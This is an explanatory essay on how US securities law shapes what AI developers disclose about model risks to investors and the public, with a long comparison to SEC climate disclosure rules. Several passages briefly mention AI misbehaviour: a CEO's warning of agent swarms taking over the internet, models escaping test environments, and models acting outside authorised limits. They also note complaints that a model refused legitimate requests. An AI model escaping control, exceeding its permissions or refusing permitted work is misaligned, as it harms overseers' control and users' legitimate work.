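# How AI companies describe the risks of their technology to investors and to the public

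## What AI companies must tell investors, and where they say the rest

Companies that train large AI models describe the dangers of those models in papers for private investors, stock-market filings, product announcements and technical reports on safety. US law requires a section on risk in some of these documents and lets buyers of shares sue over mistakes in them, but it prescribes nothing for others. Anyone comparing what AI companies tell investors with what they tell the public has to start with these legal differences, because they explain many of the mismatches between documents.

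On 26 October 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its prospectus, the document that offers shares to the public. In it, the company warned that the abilities of its models may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" matching safety measures (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Two weeks later, Anthropic launched a new model and told customers in the launch post, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), that Fable has "strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards to guard against misuse".

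The warning in a prospectus and the description in a launch post can both be true, because the warning concerns what might go wrong for a shareholder over the coming years, while the launch post describes a product on sale that day. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the sale of shares, sets out what a prospectus must contain, but no federal agency does the same for a launch post.

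### What "material" means

Most duties in US securities law cover only "material" facts. The Supreme Court defined the word in TSC Industries v. Northway (1976), a dispute over the documents a company sends shareholders before a vote. A fact counts as material if a reasonable shareholder would be substantially likely to see it as important when casting a vote. For an omitted fact, the Court asked whether disclosing it would have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available.

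Basic v. Levinson (1988) extended that definition to people who buy and sell shares. Basic, a manufacturer, had falsely denied that it was in merger talks. The Court held that whether a possible event is material depends on its probability weighed against its magnitude, a test that is awkward to apply to a very unlikely catastrophe.

In both cases, a fact is immaterial if it would not affect a reasonable investor's decision to buy the shares, even if it matters a great deal to people who live near a data centre or to everyone alive. A company has to publish a material fact only if a required form calls for it or if an earlier statement would be misleading without it.

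### Private rounds

Young AI companies raise most of their money through private placements, which are sales of shares to selected investors without a public prospectus. Anthropic (2026) announced a $65 billion private round on 28 May 2026. The investors in such a round are venture funds, sovereign wealth funds and large technology companies, which typically get a slide deck, financial projections and access to a folder of contracts.

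No rule requires a company that sells securities privately to give investors a section on risk. The Securities Act of 1933 exempts sales that do not involve a public offering, and the Supreme Court explained in SEC v. Ralston Purina (1953) that the exemption is for buyers who can fend for themselves and can obtain the information that registration would have given them. The SEC put this idea into practice in Regulation D, which lets a company that sells only to "accredited" investors (institutions, and individuals above certain levels of income or wealth) raise any amount without having to give them any particular document. The company files a short notice, Form D, which has no section for risks.

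In private sales, the theory is that someone investing a billion dollars will ask about the risks, and perhaps they do. Large investors can also have the answers written into the purchase contract as warranties, so that a false answer is a breach of contract. The general ban on securities fraud covers private sales too. But the public does not see the questions or the answers. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, which tried to reconstruct Anthropic's finances before the company published any, relied partly on investor materials that had reached the press. Outsiders can usually compare what a company told its private investors with what it told everyone else only if the investor materials leak.

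Anthropic closed a private placement on 20 November 2026, the same day it closed its public offering. *Anthropic announces closing of initial public offering* (overfeed.news, 2026) put the placement at about $26.0 billion, at the same $83 a share that the public paid. The private buyers could read the prospectus, but they cannot rely on the strict liability that the law attaches to it, because their shares were not part of the registered offering.

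### The prospectus

To sell shares to the general public, a company must register them with the SEC on Form S-1, whose main part is the prospectus. Fund managers and analysts read the prospectus closely, and so do journalists, because it is often the first detailed account of a private company's business. A rulebook called Regulation S-K sets out what it must contain, and two of the rulebook's items are relevant to the dangers of AI.

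Item 105, as reprinted by the National Law Review, requires a company to discuss its "risk factors", the material factors that make an investment in it "speculative or risky". Each risk must appear under a heading that adequately describes it. The company must also concisely explain how each risk affects it or its shares, according to FindLaw's text of the rule. If the section runs past 15 pages, the company must put a summary of no more than two pages near the front. Warnings that would fit almost any company go at the end of the section, under the caption "General Risk Factors".

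The SEC adopted this version of the rule in 2020, hoping for fewer generic warnings and potentially shorter sections, but the AI companies' sections are long. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's filing and 38 in that of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also develops AI. Both companies were subject to the same rule, so it evidently leaves a lot to the judgment of management and its lawyers.

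The duty to explain how a risk affects the company also applies to catastrophic risks. Anthropic had to explain how harm from a misused model could affect an investment in the company, but it did not have to estimate how many people the model could hurt. In one passage that Ortutay quotes, the company warns that if safety measures fall behind the models, the result may be safety incidents, regulatory intervention or damage to reputation, which "could adversely affect our business". Item 105 would not cover a harm that fell entirely on outsiders and led to no lawsuit, new regulation or loss of customers.

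Companies have good reason to list too many risks, because adding a warning does them little harm, while they may be sued over a risk they left out. The practising lawyers Gelfond, Wechsler and Cohen (2018) observed in *Top 10 Practice Tips* that investors rarely base a decision solely on the risk factors. A long list is therefore weak evidence of what the executives believe, but it is still some evidence, because SpaceX faced the same incentive and wrote less than half as much.

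Item 303 requires a section called "Management's Discussion and Analysis", in which executives explain the accounts. According to Deloitte's accounting guide, *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, the section must cover known trends and uncertainties that are "reasonably likely" to change the company's future finances materially. The SEC set out a two-step test for this in 1989. Management first asks whether a known trend is reasonably likely to occur. If it cannot conclude that the trend is unlikely, it must assume the trend will occur and disclose it, unless a material effect is still not reasonably likely. The SEC's revision of the item, published in the Federal Register in 2021 as *Management's Discussion and Analysis, Selected Financial Data, and Supplementary Financial Information*, kept known trends among the required topics.

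The SEC's staff manual, which Deloitte's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Position and Results of Operations* reproduces, applies the same threshold to commitments that could drain a company's cash. For an AI developer, these include contracts for computing power, which Mills put at $750 billion in Anthropic's case. A safety problem comes under Item 303 once it starts to affect the company's finances, for example when customers cancel after a break-in. The risk that a future model escapes control normally belongs only under Item 105.

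Investors can enforce these requirements under Section 11 of the Securities Act. A buyer of the registered shares can sue if the registration statement, when it took effect, contained an untrue statement of a material fact, or left out a material fact that the rules required or that was needed to keep the text from being misleading. The buyer does not have to prove intent to deceive, and in most cases does not have to have read the document. The company cannot defend itself by showing that it was careful. Its directors, the officers who signed the statement and the banks that underwrote the sale can avoid liability if they prove that they investigated reasonably. Auditors can be liable for the parts they certified.

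Damages start with the price the buyer paid, capped at the offering price, minus what the shares were worth at the time of the suit or what the buyer sold them for. Claims from Anthropic's offering could therefore in theory total as much as its gross proceeds, about $93.5 billion according to overfeed.news. No court is likely to award anything close to that, but the figure helps explain why lawyers go over every sentence of a prospectus.

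The registration statement's effective date also matters. The SEC declared Anthropic's registration effective on 18 November, according to the company's pricing notice (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic had already launched Fable 5.2 by then, so the prospectus had to be consistent with anything material the company had learned from testing that model.

### What a company may say while an offering is pending

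The Securities Act forbids a company to offer its shares before it publicly files a registration statement. The SEC reads "offer" broadly, to include publicity that raises public interest in the shares. If a company breaks this rule, which lawyers call "gun-jumping", the SEC can delay the offering, and buyers may gain the right to return their shares for a refund. *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders while the company's 2004 offering was pending, and Google ended up attaching the whole interview to its prospectus.

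Rule 135 allows a company to publish a limited notice of a planned offering. The company may state what kind of security it will sell, roughly when and for what purpose, and it must add that the notice is not an offer. Anthropic used this rule on 1 June 2026. In seven sentences, it announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft Form S-1, that it had not set the number of shares or the price, and that the offering would depend on market conditions and other factors. The notice did not discuss Anthropic's models or their dangers, and Rule 135 did not permit it to include either. MLex's *Anthropic submits confidential S-1 to SEC in advance of IPO* (2026) pointed out that day that the draft, which contains the company's account of the risks, remained confidential.

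That confidentiality is temporary. Allmind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains that a company must publicly file its S-1, along with every earlier draft it submitted, at least 15 days before its "road show", the round of presentations to investors. Readers can then compare the drafts to see how the wording of a risk changed during the SEC's review.

Rule 169 lets a company preparing to go public keep releasing factual business information and advertising its products, provided that it did so before and addresses people such as customers rather than investors. General talk about AI is harder to classify. In September 2026, after Anthropic had submitted its draft S-1 to the SEC, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet, according to Ortutay. Such a warning does not look like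 an invitation to buy shares, but the industry's critics and defenders disagree about whether it works as one by advertising how powerful the technology is.

After the public filing, the company may pitch to investors as long as its written offers meet the SEC's requirements for a prospectus. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) reported that in Anthropic's road-show video, Amodei spoke of a possible "age of miracles" and said the company must manage the technology's risks carefully. Under Section 12(a)(2) of the Securities Act, sellers are liable to buyers for misleading statements in such pitches unless they can show that they took reasonable care.

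### Annual reports, quarterly reports and earnings calls

Once its shares trade, a company must keep its account of risk up to date. Its annual report, Form 10-K, covers risks again under Items 105 and 303. In its quarterly report, Form 10-Q, the company only has to report material changes to its risk factors, according to a practice note by Lexis Practice Advisor. Shareholders, lenders and analysts read these reports, and the chief executive and finance chief personally certify each one. Anthropic has traded only since 19 November 2026 and has yet to file its first annual report.

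Investors who sue over these reports mostly rely on Rule 10b-5, which the SEC adopted in 1942, because Section 11 does not by itself cover them. The rule forbids anyone to misstate a material fact, or omit one needed to keep a statement from misleading, in connection with the purchase or sale of a security. It covers private and public companies, and both spoken and written statements. But it is much harder to use than Section 11. The investor must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, which lawyers call scienter. The investor must also have relied on the statement and lost money because of it.

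Item 303 gives investors no right of their own to sue, according to an article summary from the American Bar Association, so they tried to sue over violations of it under Rule 10b-5. Bloomberg Law's *When Rules Collide* (2017) described a case that seemed about to decide whether they could, but it ended without a ruling. The Supreme Court took up the question again in Macquarie v. Moab Partners (2024). It held that silence about a known trend violates the part of Rule 10b-5 on misleading statements only if it makes something the company did say misleading.

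Many companies also hold earnings calls, though no law requires them to. Executives present the quarter's results and then answer analysts' questions without a script, which makes the call the most spontaneous of the channels. Another SEC rule, Regulation FD, bars public companies from giving material news to analysts before everyone else. Rule 10b-5 applies to what the executives say. A 1995 statute protects their forecasts from private suits if the forecasts come with "meaningful cautionary statements", so many calls open with a reference to the risk factors in the latest filing. The statute does not protect forecasts made in initial public offerings, so a company going public has to be more careful with predictions than one already listed.

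### Launch posts

Developers, business customers and reporters read launch posts. The company chooses what goes in them, but if it deceives customers about a product, the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can act under consumer-protection law.

Investors also read launch posts, and the ban on misleading them covers statements outside official filings. *Disclosing Risk Factors in Municipal Securities Offerings* (2023), a paper by the National Association of Bond Lawyers, explains that cities and states that sell bonds must not make statements that mislead about a material fact, whether in an offering document or elsewhere. Rule 10b-5 applies to companies in the same way, as long as investors would be expected to rely on the statement.

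Listing makes it easier for investors to sue a company over its public statements. Buyers in a private round who sue over a launch post have to show that they relied on it. For shares that trade in an efficient market, Basic v. Levinson lets a court presume that the price reflected every important public statement, and that anyone who bought at that price relied on it. A sentence that Anthropic wrote for programmers before 19 November carried little risk of a shareholder class action, but the same sentence written after that date could support one.

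Launch posts are still about the product, which affects how they discuss safety. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) compared two launches from early September. OpenAI warned that safeguards on its Astra model might mistake legitimate work for misuse and interrupt it. Anthropic promised 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions. The headline links the difference in tone to the coming IPOs, which may be right. But customers had also complained that an earlier Anthropic model refused legitimate requests, and that alone could explain why the company advertised fewer refusals.

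### System cards and risk reports

A system card is the technical and safety document that a developer publishes with a model. It reports tests of what the model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards work. The readers of system cards are mostly researchers, officials, specialist journalists and the security staff of large customers. The card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on the forum LessWrong.

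A risk report covers more than one release and gives the company's overall judgment. Risk reports and cards refer to each other. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic referred readers to its August 2026 Risk Report for more on its "increased uncertainty" after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. The public version of that report is redacted.

Developers first published these documents voluntarily, but a California law known as SB 53 has made part of the practice compulsory since January 2026. The largest developers must now publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about that risk. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is tiny compared with the theoretical exposure under Section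 11. The fixed penalty for misstatements in a system card is therefore among the smallest, even though system cards describe the dangers in the most detail. Rule 10b-5 may also apply to a system card if its contents matter to investors.

### A test for selective framing

These rules often explain why a company describes risks differently in two places. Selective framing means presenting the same known facts about risk differently to different audiences when the type of document does not explain the difference. A case counts as selective framing only if it meets four conditions.

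1. The two statements concern the same fact.
2. They address different audiences.
3. Their dates are close enough that the company knew the same things on both.
4. Neither the type of document nor the legal duty attached to it accounts for the difference.

The two Anthropic statements quoted at the start fail the first condition because one is a forecast about models in general and the other describes the safeguards on one existing model. Item 105 also requires companies to disclose what might go wrong, which they don't have to do on a product page. For a stronger case, suppose a developer's tests show that a new, more lenient filter lets through noticeably more dangerous requests. In its launch post, the developer tells customers that the filter is more convenient and just as safe, but in a prospectus the same week it lists the leniency as a new hazard. The developer could have announced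 the filter without claiming that it was just as safe.

That example understates risk, but a company can also overstate it. A developer might tell private investors that its next model will be powerful enough to be dangerous, because danger implies value, while the system card reports modest results. Inconsistent descriptions can also be simple errors. On 25 June 2026 Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which had described alignment risk, the risk that the model itself acts against its developers' intentions, as "low" where the body of the card had "very low". This was not selective framing, because both descriptions were for the same readers and the error made the company look worse.

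Outsiders can seldom show that all four conditions are met, because the first and third depend on what the company knew internally. The fourth is the most open to argument, because it depends on how much the legal duties explain.

### Four positions

People disagree about whether these rules are adequate. Defenders of existing law say the duty to disclose material risks, backed by the antifraud rules, already covers the dangers of AI. Others want the SEC to prescribe what AI companies report about safety, as it once tried to do for climate, because they think the current rules' general wording leaves too much to management. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, argues for a second prospectus for the public, since the people who would bear much of the harm do not own the shares. Some critics regard warnings of danger as partly marketing,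 a way to tell investors and customers how powerful the product is.

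## The case that existing disclosure law is enough

The SEC's leaders think investors need no special rule on AI. A company must already disclose a material risk whatever its cause, so a developer whose models could seriously damage its business must warn shareholders of that risk, just as a drug maker must warn them of side effects that could ruin sales of its main product. Paul Atkins, the agency's chair, set out this view on 4 December in his *Remarks At The Investor Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), the same day a committee of outside advisers voted to ask the SEC for guidance on AI disclosure. He said investors "can rely on our current principles-based rules" to learn how AI affects companies.

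A principles-based rule states a general test and leaves each company to apply it, while a prescriptive rule lists topics that every company must cover. In *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses AI and Capital Markets* (2026), a March speech, Atkins applied the Supreme Court's definition of materiality to AI unchanged. He warned that disclosure "swiftly loses its discipline" if every new technology brings new line items, which are specific topics that companies must report on.

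### How a general standard covers a new danger

The materiality test is not limited to particular technologies, so the duty to disclose can expand as a technology becomes more dangerous. Suppose a developer's model breaks out of a test environment and damages another company's computers. Another such incident now looks more probable, and a risk that was too remote to mention may have become material without any action by a regulator. If so, the developer has to describe it in its next prospectus or annual report. Under a rule that listed specific risks, investors might have to wait years for the SEC to add this one.

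In June 2024, SEC staff also said that existing requirements could already apply to material information about AI, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026). When reading filings, they would consider whether a company had described its own risks, said which uses of AI were planned or under way, and had a reasonable basis for its claims about AI's prospects. They added that they were creating no new obligations. Most of this is aimed at companies that oversell AI, and only the point about a company's own risks has much to do with danger.

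SEC staff review also helps enforce the general standard before a company lists. The National Law Review (2026) compared SpaceX's confidential draft registration statement of 30 March 2026 with the public version of 20 May and found changes to the risk factors of the kind SEC reviewers often request. But investors cannot know whether the reviewers prompted a particular change until the SEC releases its letters to the company.

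The weakness of relying on existing disclosure law is that management makes the first judgment about what is material. *Defending the Disclosure Ecosystem* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) says that companies tend to avoid drawing attention to bad news, and proposes using shareholder votes as outside evidence of what investors care about. At Apple's 2024 meeting, a proposal for more transparency about AI failed but received 37.5% of the votes. With that much support, it is hard to argue that no reasonable shareholder would find the information important.

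Some companies also seem unsure how to apply the test. Nelson Mullins' *SEC Advisory Committee Joins Public Companies in Seeking AI-Related Disclosure Guidance* reported that companies had asked the SEC for help with AI disclosure. Yet the advisory committee's view of the law was close to Atkins's. In a draft that *SEC Investor Advisory Committee* (2025) reprinted in part, the committee called several existing items of Regulation S-K "flexible" enough for AI disclosure and recommended adding guidance to them.

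### Anthropic's warning

The best evidence that existing disclosure law is enough is Anthropic's prospectus. In October 2026, with no AI disclosure rule in force, the company warned prospective shareholders of existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival. An AI-specific rule could hardly have produced a graver warning. The filing is also evidence against the claims that securities law doesn't cover catastrophic risks and that lawyers would never let a company disclose them.

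Opponents reply that one company's choice shows nothing about the others. Anthropic has made safety central to its public identity, and it is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose, so it might have published the warning even if the law had not required it. If Item 105 did require the warning, other listed developers of similar models should have had to give one too, so their filings are better evidence of what the rule requires.

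It is fair to reply that Anthropic's filing shows that current law permits a frank warning, but doesn't show what happens when a company would rather keep quiet.

### What the enforcement division is examining

A general standard also depends on enforcement. On 30 October 2026, David Woodcock, the SEC's enforcement director, told Reuters that the agency was examining AI companies' disclosures. He said his main concern was that companies make "accurate disclosures about material information", and that "enforcement will be present" where they do not (Prentice, 2026, *US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*).

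Prentice linked the scrutiny to fears of an AI bubble. Technology shares had fallen that week after companies revealed how fast they were spending cash, and investors were worried about circular deals, such as a chip maker investing in an AI company that then spends the money on the chip maker's products. The article did not mention the safety of AI models. Woodcock mentioned superintelligence only to say that it and AI make scams cheaper to produce. Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* likewise described two targets: fraudsters who use AI to dupe people on social media, and companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly.

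Woodcock said that companies must give investors the full picture of potential risks, a statement broad enough to cover a developer that hides a dangerous test result. But he named no company, and neither account indicates that the SEC has compared what a developer told investors about safety with what its engineers knew. The agency's past AI cases were about AI washing, such as investment advisers falsely claiming to use AI.

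### Long lists of risks

Atkins's main argument against new requirements is that too much information hides what matters. In TSC v. Northway, the Supreme Court likewise worried that a low materiality threshold would bury shareholders in trivia. When the SEC announced a review of Regulation S-K in January 2026, it said it wanted to avoid compelling disclosure of an "avalanche" of immaterial information, according to Taft's *SEC Releases Statement on Reforming Regulation S-K Disclosure Requirements* (2026).

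Atkins discussed risk factors in February, in *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival* (2026). He was a commissioner in 2005, when the SEC extended risk factors from prospectuses to annual reports. He and his colleagues expected perhaps two or three pages on "what keeps management up at night". The section is now, on average, one of the longest in the annual report. The 2020 summary requirement did little to shorten it. Many companies kept the long version and added a summary, and at many large companies the section got longer.

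His explanation is that companies write risk factors to protect themselves in court. Under the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, judges may dismiss a claim over a forecast that came with specific enough warnings. Foley & Lardner's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026) describes how companies therefore list everything from geopolitical tension to natural disasters, in case an accident in the news leads to a lawsuit over a failure to warn.

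Atkins suggested two remedies. The SEC or each company could keep a separate list of risks common to most businesses, like the general terms and conditions of a contract, so that the annual report covers only risks particular to that company. Alternatively, the SEC could create a safe harbor, protecting companies from liability if they leave out the effects of publicised events likely to affect most companies. James Moloney, head of the SEC's corporate finance division, shares Atkins's view that the risk sections are too long and defensive, according to Jones Day's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities* (2026).

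Companies and investors disagree about the safe harbor. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, a research group, supported such protections in *Optimizing the U.S. Public Company Disclosure Framework* (2026). The New York City Comptroller's Office, which helps oversee the city's pension funds, told the SEC that "liability drives reliability", according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate*.

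The effect on AI developers would depend largely on where the SEC drew the line between common and particular risks. A wave of cyberattacks by AI agents could affect most companies, so a retailer could reasonably leave that risk to the common list. The developer whose model carried out the attacks should not be able to do the same, but it might try to if the safe harbor were loosely worded. With careful wording, either remedy could make the risks particular to a developer easier to find.

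The overload argument is therefore a good reason to cut boilerplate but a weaker reason to reject a rule on AI safety. Atkins himself says the SEC's rule is probably not what makes risk factors long. A short safety section under its own heading might even help a reader who would otherwise have to search all of Anthropic's risk factors. The argument would be stronger against a rule that made thousands of ordinary companies report on AI whether or not it mattered to them.

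### Annual reports without risk factors

Another part of Atkins's programme is harder to reconcile with his defence of existing law. On 19 May 2026, the SEC proposed to sort listed companies into two main groups, "large accelerated filers" and everyone else. Foley & Lardner's *SEC Proposes Reforms to Filer Status Categories and Expanded Disclosure Accommodations* (2026) explains that the second group, about 80% of listed companies, would no longer have to include risk factors in their annual or quarterly reports.

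A company would enter the large group only if its publicly held shares were worth at least $2 billion, up from $700 million, and at least 60 months had passed since its initial public offering. Bloomberg Tax's *SEC Floats Reducing Issuer Disclosures in Push for More IPOs* (2026) named SpaceX as a possible beneficiary of the proposal, which Atkins presented as part of a push to "Make IPOs Great Again". If the SEC adopts the proposal as written and applies it to companies that have already listed, Anthropic will not have to publish risk factors in an annual report until late 2031 at the earliest.

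In December 2025, Atkins said that existing rules let companies tell investors when AI is "a material risk factor". Under the May proposal, newly listed developers could still do so, but they would no longer have to in their annual reports. They would still have to discuss known trends under Item 303, and any new prospectus would need its own risk section. The antifraud rules would remain, but Macquarie v. Moab Partners limits their use against a company that simply stays silent.

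Defenders of the plan have two good answers. Most newly listed companies would probably keep writing risk factors anyway, because the warnings help protect their forecasts from lawsuits. And a company that stays private publishes no risk factors, so investors could learn more overall if more developers listed because their duties were lighter. But Anthropic and SpaceX both went public without lighter duties.

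The SEC has also proposed letting companies report twice a year instead of quarterly, according to LexBlog's *Updated SEC Rulemaking Agenda Published* (2026). The new half-yearly form would include material changes to risk factors, as Cahill's *SEC Proposed Rules Would Overhaul Public Company Reporting* notes, but investors could wait longer for them. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 in the second half of 2026, so a single half-yearly update might have to cover several models. The SEC's agenda scheduled a wider proposal on disclosure practices for October. On 13 November, the SEC (2026) published a proposal limited to executive and director pay, and Atkins's two remedies for long risk sections have apparently not yet been proposed as rules.

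### Rules that name a topic

A second argument for general standards is that a list of topics goes out of date. In 2006, for example, the SEC decided that guarding an executive's home was a perk, which companies had to report as pay. Atkins argues that threats to executives have changed since then and that such protection is now often necessary. The SEC's November proposal would raise the threshold for reporting perks from $10,000 to $150,000. By contrast, the SEC first advised companies in 1964 to summarise what made an offering "speculative", according to Corporate Compliance Insights' *SEC Risk Disclosure Rule Changes*, and Item 105 still uses that word.

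AI changes much faster than executive pay. If the SEC had turned its staff's 2024 questions into a rule, companies would now be reporting on how they use AI and whether their claims about it are reasonable. None of the questions that EconoTimes summarised deals with a model that acts against its developer's wishes. A requirement to report scores on a particular safety test could become useless within months, once every new model passed it.

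But a rule can cover a subject without fixing the details. Item 106 of Regulation S-K, which the SEC adopted in 2023, requires companies to describe how they manage material cybersecurity risks, but it does not list kinds of attack. A similar item on AI safety could require developers to describe how they test their models and what serious incidents they have had. Those requirements would probably stay relevant as the technology changes. The objection is strongest against fixed measurements and detailed checklists.

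### Compelled speech

Opponents of compulsory disclosure can also appeal to the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people or companies say things, though Atkins did not do so in either of his speeches on AI. The argument rests largely on National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC, a case about minerals whose sale helped finance armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In 2010, Congress ordered the SEC to make companies report on their use of these minerals. The SEC's rule required some companies to state, in a report and on their websites, that products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'".

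The federal appeals court in Washington struck down that requirement in 2014 and confirmed its decision in 2015. Courts are lenient when the government requires "purely factual and uncontroversial" statements in advertising. The majority held that this leniency did not apply because the label was not advertising. Even if it had been, the majority held, the label was controversial because it implied that a company shared moral responsibility for a war. The SEC therefore had to show that the label would help reduce the violence, and it could not.

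A rule that forced developers to call their models a threat to humanity would face the same objection, because experts disagree about that claim and a company may sincerely reject it. Forcing a company to publish a probability of catastrophe would also be legally risky, because any such figure is largely a matter of opinion. But the court left most of the minerals rule in place, including the duty to investigate and report where the minerals came from. By analogy, the SEC would be in a stronger legal position if it asked developers what tests they had run, what the results were and how many serious incidents had occurred.

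A rule's purpose also matters. Congress wanted the minerals rule to reduce violence abroad, whereas the SEC could defend an AI rule as giving shareholders information they need to value a company. If the compelled-speech objection were enough to defeat that kind of rule, it would also threaten Item 105, which already compels companies to explain what makes their shares risky.

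## The case for an AI safety disclosure rule modelled on climate

Suppose two listed AI developers both tell shareholders that their models sometimes act outside their authorised limits. This happened twice last year at one company and forty times at the other. Both warnings are true and could satisfy Item 105, but shareholders cannot tell from them which company had more incidents. Supporters of a dedicated rule think a general disclosure duty will keep producing statements like these. They want regulators to specify the topics every developer must cover, the measures it must use and the outside checks on what it reports, as regulators have tried to do for climate change.

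Such a rule might also make it easier to see when companies describe risks selectively. If a developer had to report forty incidents to shareholders, anyone could compare that report with the company's launch posts from the same months.

Most of the evidence that AI disclosures are hard to compare concerns companies that use AI, not those that develop it. Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports figures the committee cited for the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. About 60% of the companies view AI as a material risk, but only 40% provide AI-related disclosures and 15% disclose anything about board oversight of AI. The first two figures seem inconsistent, because Item 105 already requires companies to disclose material risks. Either about a fifth of the index is not complying or the figures count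 different things.

*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 7,800 AI-related filings on Form 8-K, which companies use to announce important events between their regular reports, and found that about two-thirds were overwhelmingly positive. This tone is not surprising, because companies often attach press releases to the form, and it does not prove that they had bad news to report. But it suggests that investors will not learn much about AI's dangers from announcements that companies write at their own discretion. Tech Policy Press' *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure* says that listed companies "disclose only platitudes".

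### How regulators built climate disclosure

Climate disclosure in the US also started from the general duty. In February 2010, the SEC published guidance on how its existing rules applied to climate change. Companies might have to discuss new climate laws, international agreements, shifts in demand for their products and damage from storms or rising seas, if these were material. The guidance did not require companies to report specific figures, and investors complained for years that the resulting statements were vague.

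The next step was voluntary. In 2015, the Financial Stability Board, an international body that watches for threats to the financial system, set up the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD). Two years later, the task force recommended 11 disclosures under four headings:

- Governance: how the board and managers oversee climate risk.
- Strategy: how climate change affects the business and its plans.
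- Risk management: how the company identifies and handles the risks.
- Metrics and targets: the figures it uses, including its emissions.

Many large companies adopted the framework, but they could leave out anything awkward. In 2021, the foundation that sets accounting standards for most countries outside the US created the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) to write stricter standards. The board's climate standard, issued in June 2023, kept the four headings and specified in much more detail what companies should report under each. It binds companies only where a government adopts it. The US has not adopted it, but K&L Gates' *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate Disclosure Rules* (2026) recommends the ISSB's standards to American companies as a guide to extra disclosure, because the standards' influence on world markets is growing.

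The SEC proposed its climate disclosure rule in March 2022 and received more than 24,000 comments over two years, according to Newsday. It adopted a narrower version by three votes to two on 6 March 2024. Harvard EELP's *SEC Climate Rescission* (2026) describes the aim as "comparable, decision-useful information" for investors.

The SEC's *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026), the agency's later proposal to repeal the rule, describes what the rule required. Companies had to describe how the board oversaw climate risks, how they identified and managed the material ones, and how those risks affected strategy and finances. Larger companies also had to report emissions from their own operations and from the electricity they bought, if those emissions were material. They had to explain their calculations and give the totals in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, which combines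 greenhouse gases according to how much they warm the planet. An outside firm had to check the emissions figures, lightly at first and, for the largest companies, later about as strictly as in a financial audit.

### How the SEC abandoned its rule

No company ever had to report under the rule. Opponents challenged it in several courts within weeks. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, took over the cases, and on 4 April 2024 the SEC suspended the rule until the court decided them. In March 2025, after a change of administration, the SEC voted to stop defending the rule. That July it asked the court to decide the case anyway. The court declined in September and put the case on hold until the SEC either formally reconsidered the rule or resumed defending it.

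The SEC proposed repealing its entire climate disclosure rule on 29 May 2026. Two of its three commissioners at the time, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, had voted against the rule in 2024. The US Chamber of Commerce supported the repeal, according to Traders Union's *SEC moves to rescind climate disclosure rule for U.S. public companies*. Managers of public pension funds opposed it in a letter to the SEC, saying that compulsory disclosure gave them information they could not always get elsewhere (Chemnick, *Public pension managers urge SEC against scrapping climate disclosures*, 2026). The comment period closed on 3 August, and the SEC has apparently not yet adopted the repeal.

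As of 10 August, when OneStop ESG's *SEC Climate Rule Status Update* (2026) appeared, no court had ruled on whether the climate rule was lawful. If the SEC finishes repealing the rule before the Eighth Circuit decides the case, the court could dismiss it as moot (DLA Piper, 2026). The states and businesses that challenged the rule seem to want a ruling, since in May they asked the court either to strike the rule down without argument or to schedule a hearing. A ruling would show how far the SEC can go in requiring disclosure on a single topic, which anyone drafting an AI rule would need to know.

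Companies must still disclose material climate matters under the general rules, as Venable's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) notes. Federal climate disclosure requirements are therefore roughly the same as they were in 2010.

### Europe and California

The European Union went further than the SEC and then retreated. Its Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive of 2022 was due to require about 50,000 companies to report how climate change and other social and environmental problems affect their finances, and how they affect people and the environment. In February 2025, the European Commission proposed large cuts to reduce the burden on business. EU lawmakers first postponed reporting for companies that had not yet started. In December 2025 they agreed to limit the law to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in annual turnover,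 and the cuts became law in early 2026. The largest companies still have to report, but on fewer items.

California passed two climate disclosure laws in 2023. SB 253 covers companies that do business in the state and have annual revenue above $1 billion. Their first emissions reports were due by 10 August 2026, about a week after the SEC's comment period closed (Duman, 2026, *SEC Climate Disclosure Rule Heads for Rescission as California's Reporting Deadline Arrives*). SB 261 requires companies with revenue above $500 million to publish a report on their climate-related financial risks every two years, based on the TCFD framework. A federal appeals court blocked SB 261 in November 2025 while it considered a First Amendment challenge, but left SB 253 in force.

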